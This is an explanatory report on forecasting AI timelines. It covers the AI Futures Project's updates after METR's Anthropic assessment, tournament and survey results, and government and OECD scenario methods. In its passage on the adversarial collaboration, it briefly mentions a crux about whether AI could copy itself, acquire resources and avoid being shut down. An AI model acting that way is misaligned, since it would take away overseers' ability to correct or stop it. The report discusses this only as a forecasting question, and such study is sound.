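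His final median was still six months earlier than the May 2028 date from the simple uplift calculation, partly because uplift in the full model, like the time horizon, doubles faster as AI takes over more of the work.

Lifland moved his forecast later than the model's for the same two reasons as in December 2025. He allowed less for unknown mistakes than he had with the AI 2027 model, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

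Halstead cut the model's estimated chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, after considering reasons to move it in both directions. Early results from P-Zero Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments, at least on tasks with checkable answers. He took this as a sign that human-level coding might be nearer too. But he also thought AI's reliability and judgement might improve more slowly than its technical skill and become the limiting factor, and he allowed for unknown problems.

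These adjustments barely changed the earliest dates. The three forecasters nearly agree about how soon an Automated Coder could arrive, with 10% dates within five months of one another. They disagree much more about how long it could take if something goes wrong, and their 90% dates are 40 years apart. A table of medians would hide most of this disagreement, because the medians differ by only two years.

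### METR's report and the move to 2027

In November the project changed its forecasts much more, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to extracts published by Zvi Mowshowitz, METR's researchers had interviewed about 15 key staff and seen scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic progress and computing use, and internal survey results.

METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't have been surprised by a true factor of 1.3 or 3, and it thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025.

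Lifland and colleagues needed a narrower quantity for their model, the acceleration caused by AI alone. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration. A rough calculation from METR's benchmark figure of 1.9 comes out close to the project's estimate of 1.7:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.7

Even if the 80% guess is exactly right, replacing 1.9 with 1.3 and 3 gives a range of speed-ups from about 1.2 to 2.6, and a speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising.

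The project then tried several ways of turning the estimate into a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Linear extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
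| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, assuming AI can drive an explosion through software alone | During 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The February 2027 date comes from a standard way of updating a simulation, which is to discard the runs that don't match what happened. But less than 4% of the runs with Kokotajlo's values had reached a 1.7-fold speed-up by November, so the new date rests on a small and unusual fraction of them. When a model gives such a low probability to what then happens, its users should also consider that the model may be wrong. For example, a forecaster might start with 80% confidence in the model and 20% in some alternative that gave the same event a 20% chance:

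new confidence in the model = (0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 44%

Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. The date moved later when they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The simpler extrapolations matter because they don't rely on the unusual runs, and most of them still give dates in 2027. But they don't independently confirm METR's finding, because several start from it or from Anthropic's own figures.

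These results were the basis for the forecasters' shared expectation of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030, according to his statement in Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, so one report was mainly responsible for moving it about three years earlier. Mowshowitz thought the change was in the right direction but that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argued that Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements should have persuaded people months earlier.

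How much weight readers should give the project's forecasters depends partly on the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, in a passage reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed on some points.

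For outsiders, METR's figure is partly a measurement and partly an expert judgement. Outsiders can examine the trend in benchmark scores, but they have to take the 80% share largely on trust. The people who made that judgement had exceptional access and, because METR accepts no payment for such work, no direct financial interest in the answer. However, they already had some familiarity with the AI Futures Project's thinking, as a METR researcher had published a simplified version of the project's forecasting model in February.

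The strongest evidence for slower progress is the OpenAI and Google data that Naam analysed. He said he used little if any data from Anthropic because it had not released enough detail. Anthropic's progress could therefore be speeding up as METR says, while agents at OpenAI and Google still struggle with long tasks. Comparable data from all three companies would show whether the two sides really disagree about AI progress or have just studied different companies.

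### Forecasting without a slowdown

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecast dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI development. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed they did not. The group decided that all later forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because it thought this would be more informative than guessing the likelihood of various slowdowns.

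This choice leaves out developers' plans to slow down, though their plans to buy more computing power still enter the forecast through the compute projections. The omission matters more than it did a year earlier. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for slower progress, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it.

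A reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to put the possibility of a slowdown back in. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%

With these illustrative numbers, a milestone that is likely under the project's assumption becomes slightly less likely than not.

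The conditional forecast is still more useful than an unconditional one to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what the intervention would be meant to prevent. An unconditional forecast would already include a guess about what the government would do. The August version of the model also simulates the training of the leading AI system, so users can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay progress.

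But this makes the forecast harder to score. In the same November update, Lifland and colleagues urged an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments take that advice and no Superhuman AI Researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to tell from that whether the forecast was right.

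## When does a pooled number hide a disagreement about how AI progress works?

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) produced two very different answers from the same people about what looked like the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and arguing about them in teams. Some questions were about how much the largest AI experiments would cost and how quickly algorithms would become more efficient. In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, a model that uses such numbers to forecast when transformative AI will arrive.

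Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, used the superforecasters' numbers as inputs to the Direct Approach model, which gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly in a survey after the tournament, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the two figures were 65% and 16%.

The linear pool of the superforecasters' two figures is 28%, and the geometric mean of their odds is 17%. A reader can't tell from either number why the two figures are so far apart.

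### How much the inputs explain

The Direct Approach works like Cotra's biological anchors model, except that it estimates the compute needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's errors fall as its training compute grows. Epoch AI's default inputs extrapolate past trends, and its researchers don't present the output as their overall view.

| | Epoch AI's default inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
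|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on training | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Direct answer for 2070 | | 3.75% | 16% |

Spending growth made the most difference. Spending doubles every 2.4 years at 34% annual growth and every 6.6 years at 11%. The forecasters who expected slow growth argued that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for several years and that technology companies were cutting budgets. They were probably wrong about costs even then. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed.

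This is an ordinary disagreement about estimates, and it accounts for 23 of the 72 percentage points between Epoch AI's default 76% and the superforecasters' 3.75%. The other 49 points remain after the model has used the superforecasters' own numbers. (The tournament had no question about how much compute transformative AI would require, so Hadshar kept Epoch AI's default for that.)

### Four versions of the same question

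The model and the survey don't forecast the same event. Epoch AI's model dates the point at which AI reaches human-level performance on a transformative task. The survey defined transformative AI by its economic effect, as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The tournament and the survey also contained other questions about very capable AI, which Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* brings together:

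| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 | 46% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has an equally profound effect | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| World output rises more than 15% above its previous peak in a year | 3.75% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

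The four-test question, like the model's milestone, is about ability alone. On that question the superforecasters' median was 2060, five years earlier than the date the model produced with their inputs, and the experts' was six years earlier. The four tests are probably easier than the model's milestone, since one of them is learning to play an old Atari game, so the match may be partly luck. But it suggests that most of these forecasters did not think the model's dates for capable AI were far too early. They doubted instead that capable AI would make the world economy grow by 15% in a year.

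A rough calculation shows how strong that doubt was. If the superforecasters had accepted the model's 53% for capable AI, and if growth that fast requires such AI, their direct answer would imply:

P(15% growth by 2070, given capable AI by 2070) = 0.0375 ÷ 0.53 = 0.07

The same calculation for the experts gives 25%.

Hadshar thinks it very likely that the forecasters would also reject the model's assumptions. The 13% for AI that can fully replace human labour supports this, because that question is mainly about ability and the answer is far below 53%. The Bostrom question is evidence against it, because a straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, not far below the model's figure. The two answers may differ because fully replacing human labour is a much harder test than persuading Bostrom.

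Some of the answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave 15% growth a 3.75% chance by 2070 but 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' answers were 16% and 10%. The survey didn't reward accuracy or involve teamwork, so people may have answered quickly. But these errors are six points at most, too small to explain a 49-point gap. The definitions are more likely to be the main cause. That makes the 28% average misleading, because it combines a forecast about what AI will be able to do with a forecast about what will happen to the economy as a result.

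### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed about whether AI would wipe out humanity, and months of discussion barely changed their minds. To find out why, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues spent April and May 2023 running an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of the disagreement (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly researchers. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

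The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum and met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public reacted to AI. Each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of the gap.

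The participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. From about 250 ideas, the researchers chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. The crux that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. These are the answers of the pair for whom it had a typical effect:

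| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if METR finds these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers pooled the pair's chances of the finding by averaging the odds, which gives 22%. The expected gap once the answer is known is then:

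0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 = 21.6 points

The expected gap is about 5% smaller than the present gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure the change on a logarithmic scale, get 5.35%.) The gap would widen if AI turned out to have these abilities. It shrinks in expectation only because the concerned participant thinks that finding is twice as likely as the sceptic does, and would worry less if it never came. So about 5% of their disagreement about 2100 comes from different expectations about how this question will be answered by 2030.

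The figure is low partly because probability theory limits how far any crux can be expected to move a sceptic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate above 1%. The researchers also asked about one crux at a time, and several together might explain more.

The AI proofs of autumn 2026 have probably settled another crux, whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. If it did happen, the median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant would put it at 20%. These were exactly the two groups' estimates at the end of the project, so by their own account the proofs should have done almost nothing to bring them together.

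The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on much of what AI would be able to do. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed to the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

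A low probability can also come from either strong evidence that something won't happen or just a lack of evidence that it will. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for and against a risk. In several of their objections, the sceptics pointed to a lack of evidence, saying the case for catastrophe relied on theory and had few real examples behind it.

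### A gap that closes and one that doesn't

People who disagree only about whether something will happen should agree once told to assume it has. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a pilot study with eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They asked whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

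The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. Most of the disagreement was about how good AI would become at research, which METR can measure. Assuming success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to succeed at them by 2027.

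The groups' forecasts for society still differed widely. The pilot covered four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. For each event, the experts' median forecast was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

But both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. If both tripled their estimates, for example, 18% would become 54% and 0.5% would become 1.5%. The gap would grow from 17.5 to 52.5 percentage points, even though the groups agreed on how much acceleration multiplies the risk. Their disagreement would be about how likely such events are to begin with.

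The groups may also have imagined different futures, since the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this. The sample was also tiny, and the median of eight answers is the average of the middle two, so one person changing their mind can move it a lot. METR calls the results suggestive, and the pilot is better evidence of where to look for a disagreement than of its size.

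### Economists and the effects of AI

Economists can disagree about future growth because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they disagree about how the same progress would affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey designed to separate the two. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public estimated how likely AI progress was to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. They also forecast the US economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one had come true.

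The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. In the rapid-progress scenario, where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, the medians were 3.3% and 3.5%. The superforecasters' median for the late 2040s in that scenario was 4%, and the median of their 90th-percentile forecasts was 7%. These forecasts are five-year averages for one country, so they aren't directly comparable with the tournament's question about the world economy. But they fit the idea that superforecasters can expect very capable AI and still consider 15% growth very unlikely.

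Karger and colleagues then divided up the variance in the pooled forecasts. They applied the variance rule from the two-camp example twice, first to scenarios and then to forecasters:

| Source of variance among economists | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
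| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about AI progress. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 analysis, which Karger and colleagues quote as concluding that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

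A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Moving the 13 points of probability between those figures from moderate to rapid progress adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are just 0.7 points apart. But when all the economists assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

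The method counts some disagreement about AI progress as disagreement about economics. It merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so economists who disagree about which is more likely appear to disagree about AI's economic effects. By a rough estimate, this accounts for 2% of the total variance in 2030 growth, too little to change the conclusion. The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and disagreement about the next 20 years of AI progress also counts as disagreement about economic effects.

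The rapid scenario has no upper limit either, so one person might picture AI that only just meets the description while another pictures something far more capable. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the dispute between economists and AI developers, even if the finding holds among economists.

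These results are a reason to be careful mainly with pooled forecasts of AI's effects. A forecast of when an Automated Coder will arrive is about what AI can do, so disagreement about AI's economic effects matters much less to it.

For their main results, Karger and colleagues use the median of the forecasters' answers at each percentile, which they expect to be more accurate than a linear pool. They use the linear pool to study disagreement because it preserves the differences between forecasters. For growth in the late 2020s under rapid progress, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 1.2–5.5% using medians and 1.2–6.4% using the linear pool.

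### How to recognise a structural disagreement

The most visible sign of disagreement is a pooled distribution with more than one peak, like the clusters near 0% and 100% that Adamczewski found in the AI Impacts answers. But a single peak doesn't show that people agree. When two equally large camps have bell curves with the same standard deviation, the linear pool has two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Camps centred on 2032 and 2042, each with a standard deviation of six years, merge into one peak at 2037. Few AGI forecasters are certain of the date to within a few years, so the pool will often have one peak even when they disagree. Plotting the individual forecasts avoids this problem.

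People who react in opposite ways to the same news are probably using different theories. They must disagree about whether the news is more likely if the claim is true or if it is false. In the adversarial collaboration, one concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk by ten points if METR found dangerous abilities, because it would mean powerful AI was coming sooner. Another concerned participant would have worried less, because it would mean the testing worked. Both estimates went into the same median, but more findings of this kind would move the two estimates further apart.

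If two groups still disagree after a question's definition changes, wording is less likely to explain the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether the sceptics' estimates were low only because killing everyone is so difficult, by also asking for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so most of the gap did not come from disagreement about whether a few people would survive. In the tournament, by contrast, changing the target from economic growth to passing tests removed most of the apparent conflict with the model.

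Conditional forecasts give the most direct test, because they allow a reader to calculate how much of a gap an assumption removes:

share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap with the assumption ÷ gap without it)

This measure is 1 − 2.5 ÷ 12, or 79%, for a threefold acceleration in METR's pilot. It is negative for the economists, because the middle half of their forecasts for economic growth in 2030 spanned one percentage point overall but 1.6 points when they all assumed rapid AI progress.

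Identifying the theories involved requires reading people's reasons, because none of these signs shows which theories people hold. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, sorts the premises speakers use in debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It traces the speakers' disagreement about existential risk to the causal premises.

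### Noise, and averages that beat every theory

Some apparent disagreements about how AI progress works are only noise. An inconsistent answer can look like an unusual theory, especially in a small group. In Karger and colleagues' survey, between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, were mathematically inconsistent, and the researchers left them out of the variance analysis.

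Discussion should reduce noise, since people can correct misreadings and share facts. In the tournament, it narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI by 38% but widened the spread of the AI specialists' dates by 35%. The specialists may have really disagreed, but there were only nine of them, and the superforecasters may have converged out of deference to one another.

Failing to agree after a long debate is also weak evidence of rival theories, because it is so common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of these researchers had run studies together, but nobody can run a study of the year 2100. Stubbornness or a shortage of evidence could explain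 the lasting disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group just as well as different theories could.

Even when a disagreement is structural, the average can be closer to the truth than either side. Suppose one camp forecasts 2030 and another 2050. If the milestone arrives in 2038, the camps are off by 8 and 12 years, but their average, 2040, is off by only 2. If it arrives in 2027, the camps are off by 3 and 23 years and the average by 13, which is also the expected error from picking a camp at random. The average never does worse than that expected error, and it does better whenever the truth falls between the two forecasts. This is a good argument for averaging when a reader needs one best guess and can't tell which theory is better.

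Averaging the camps' forecasts helps more when they are wrong in opposite directions. The tournament's superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, so the average was seven and a half years late and the experts' forecast alone would have been a better guide. Averaging could work better for forecasts of AI's economic effects. If growth reached 8% a year in the 2040s, the economists who expect 3.5% even after rapid progress and the people who expect 15% or more would both be wrong, but the average of the two figures, about 9%, would be close.

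## How do scenario studies keep the inputs apart?

Averaging suits a reader who needs one best guess. Someone planning a benefits system or a power grid may care more about avoiding disaster if the less popular theory is right. Futures researchers therefore write several scenarios without combining them. Three studies published in 2026 do this for AI, but none keeps trends, expert judgement and developers' plans completely apart.

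### From uncertain drivers to a few futures

Researchers start by listing drivers, which are important factors that could plausibly turn out in very different ways. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023. The office chose five drivers, including AI capability and geopolitics, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations.

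The office then used morphological analysis, which means checking every outcome against every other and discarding combinations that don't make sense. This saves a lot of work because a single impossible pair rules out a quarter of all combinations. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. The office wrote a detailed account of each of the five.

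The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of drivers. CFG, a European think tank, cut 25 candidate drivers to nine for its AI scenarios, but with two possible values each, nine drivers still give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It tried to choose drivers that do not follow from one another. For example, it left out job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work alone.

The last step is to test decisions against every scenario. Suppose a government is choosing between two retraining schemes, with these illustrative net benefits in millions of dollars:

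| | AI progress stalls | Moderate progress | AI progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scheme, sized for moderate progress | −40 | 50 | −60 |
| Expandable scheme | −10 | 30 | 40 |

An official who plans only for the middle case will pick the fixed scheme, which does $20 million better there. But the expandable scheme does $30 million better if progress stalls and $100 million better if it accelerates. The table shows that the fixed scheme is the better choice only in the middle case, and officials can see this without agreeing on how likely each case is.

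### The OECD's four trajectories

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published four trajectories for AI up to 2030 as a baseline for studying its effects. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, gave each trajectory its own version of METR's time-horizon trend:

| Trajectory | Assumption about the trend | Software tasks AI completes half the time, mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
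|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Computing power of chips |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

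(These are 24-hour days, so 24 days means 576 hours of human work, or more than three months in a full-time job.)

The researchers made the same calculation for six other kinds of task, because AI improves much faster at some kinds than at others. The length of the scientific questions that AI could answer was doubling every two and a half months, while the time it could drive without human help was doubling every 20 months.

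To help decide which futures were plausible, the team interviewed nine specialists in AI and robotics, and a larger expert group reviewed the scenarios. The specialists mostly expected an outcome between the slowing and continuing trajectories, but all of them thought a wide range was plausible. Hobbs and colleagues gave the trajectories no probabilities because they thought the uncertainty was too great. Readers can still infer a rough ranking from the two trajectories the specialists expected.

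Developers' plans have a smaller role, as arguments for or against a trajectory. For example, the five highest-spending US technology companies were projected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026, which Hobbs and colleagues count as evidence against a slowdown. They add that some of this spending may be for serving customers rather than building better models. None of the four trajectories shows what would happen if developers did exactly what they have announced.

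### One level of ability, two economies

The UK's 2026 scenarios have six drivers, because the office now treats labour displacement separately from adoption. It scores each driver from 1 to 5. Two of the five scenarios have the same score for capability but very different outcomes:

| Driver | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3 | 3 |
| Distribution and access | 3 | 1 |
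| Security | 5 | 4 |
| Adoption | 4 | 5 |
| Labour displacement | 2 | 4 |
| Global cooperation | 5 | 1 |

In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does. In the first scenario, people stay involved in most tasks, unemployment remains stable and the economy booms. In the second, companies automate whole jobs, only half of the displaced workers find new ones, and unemployment rises to recession levels. A finance ministry could not tell from a date for AGI, pooled or not, which of these to prepare for. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues disagreed much more about AI's effects than about its progress, so scenarios that varied only capability would leave out most of their disagreement.

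Measured trends have less influence on the Government Office for Science's scenarios than on the OECD study. The office treats METR's data as one source among many and warns that its high-capability scenarios do not simply extrapolate any benchmark. The scenarios rely mostly on judgement. More than 70 experts contributed to the original set, which the office updated through workshops and peer review. The office cites investment and revenue to show how much the industry has grown since 2023, but the scenarios' six drivers do not include whether developers will carry out their plans.

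The scenarios also assume that the UK government takes no new action, so that a department can add a policy and see how the outcome changes. This makes them conditional, like the AI Futures Project's forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown.

### RAND's three archetypes

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise decision-makers against treating forecasts as independent data points to average. They think it is more useful to understand the theory of technological change behind each forecast, and they sort experts into three archetypes:

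| Archetype | Main belief | Expected timing |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Current methods are enough, given more computing power and modest improvements | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates | Deep learning is the right foundation but needs important new ideas | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, or the 2050s or later for the most sceptical |
| Economic sceptics | Companies and institutions will absorb even very capable AI slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

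Dario Amodei of Anthropic is their example of a scaling maximalist. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a paradigm-shift advocate who argues that today's language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and can't plan.

Averaging forecasts can mislead even when the forecasters don't disagree, because they may be predicting different events. If a maximalist expects AGI in 2030 and an economic sceptic expects a transformed economy in 2045, the average would be 2037 or 2038, which isn't a forecast of either event.

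Sarma and colleagues trace the archetypes to three cruxes. The first is whether scaling up current methods will be enough for AGI. They expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle problems unlike those in their training data. The second is how quickly capable AI will spread through the economy. The third is how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level at important mental tasks. The most direct evidence for that is how much AI research is done by AI systems.

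They also keep the kinds of evidence separate by rating how robust each one is. Trends in computing power, capital investment and the general movement towards earlier dates get a high rating, the continuation of scaling laws a medium one, and specific dates and economic forecasts a low one. The rating reflects how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. The high rating for investment seems inconsistent with the independence criterion, since Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that companies' spending and predictions reinforce each other.

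RAND also advises governments to base different decisions on different evidence. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before it goes on sale. Help for displaced workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, although governments need years to pass the laws and set up the schemes. Funding for research and training should continue regardless of the forecasts. A government following this advice needs to track several indicators and may never need a single date for AGI.

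### A separate column for promises

Energy forecasters handle stated plans more neatly, by projecting their effects separately. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, publishes several projections. One follows the policies that governments have adopted or are putting into effect. Another, introduced in 2021, assumes that governments meet all their announced climate pledges in full and on time. In the agency's 2024 outlook, existing policies led to about 2.4°C of warming by 2100 and the pledges to about 1.7°C. The agency does not present either projection as a forecast.

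The 0.7°C difference between the two projections is the projected warming that depends on whether governments keep their promises. Averaging the projections would give 2.05°C and hide that difference.

An AI version could start with computing power. Take the developer from the earlier example, with three gigawatts of data centres under construction and seven more announced. An analyst could publish both figures:

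| Projection | What it includes | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Under way | Sites under construction and contracts the developer cannot cancel | 3 gigawatts |
| Announced | Every planned site, opening on time | 10 gigawatts |

Going from three gigawatts to ten takes about 1.7 doublings. If computing power for training would otherwise double every six months, the promises make the two projections reach any given level about ten months apart. Some of the data for this comparison already exist, such as the split between Anthropic's firm commitments and its cancelable or planned contracts.

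The agency also works backwards from a goal in another projection, which sets out what would have to happen for the energy sector to reach net zero emissions by 2050. Redwood Research similarly worked out what AI would have to achieve during 2026 for Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI to come true. An analyst could do the same for OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but would first have to write a test for whether the target had been met, because OpenAI has not supplied one.

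The comparison with energy has limits. If a government promises to close its coal plants, analysts can calculate the emissions saved. They can't calculate how capable AI will become from a company's promise to automate AI research, because success depends on discoveries nobody can schedule. Governments also publish their laws, while AI companies keep many contracts secret and can change their targets at any time.

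AI developers plan to build faster, but some also have safety policies that could require them to pause. An AI version would therefore need one projection in which companies carry out their plans to build and another in which they also follow their safety policies. CFG considered a driver of this kind, in which a leading company crosses a danger threshold without the required protections. It left the driver out of its final nine, partly because it was very unsure whether the company would stop or find a way to continue.

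### How much to spend on each future

A government can't work out how to divide its budget from a list of scenarios alone. In the retraining example, suppose that each extra $1 million of capacity saves $10 million if progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. The extra capacity is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 10%, so any budget the government sets implies a judgment about whether it is. The OECD and UK studies don't estimate that chance, and the UK office excludes likelihoods from its scope.

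Sometimes a rough idea of the probabilities is enough. If a stall and an acceleration are equally likely, the fixed scheme is better only when moderate progress has more than a 76% chance. Few readers of the OECD study would be that confident, so most could choose the expandable scheme without agreeing on more precise probabilities. Deciding how large the scheme should be is harder.

Attaching probabilities to scenarios is the obvious remedy, but the published scenarios aren't suitable as they stand. Probabilities for a set of outcomes add up to 100% only if exactly one of them will happen. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of its five scenarios, and Hobbs and colleagues say their four don't cover every possibility. An analyst would first have to turn the scenarios into ranges that don't overlap, such as AI completing software tasks of up to a day,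 a day to a month, or longer. The wording also needs care, as LEAP's confusion between vote shares and probabilities showed.

Even then, publishing the spread of opinion would be better than publishing one pooled probability. In the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, a quarter gave rapid AI progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If acceleration in the retraining example meant the same thing as rapid progress in the survey, the first group would reject the extra capacity and the second would buy it. Seeing the spread would tell officials that the decision depends on which economists they believe.

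### How readers misread AI 2027

Detailed scenarios are easy to mistake for predictions. Because AI 2027 had a year in its title and described events month by month, many readers took 2027 as the date all its writers expected, although several had later median forecasts. When the team published new dates, one Romanian outlet announced in a headline that the end was coming later. In January 2026 the team published an article to clarify how its forecasts had changed.

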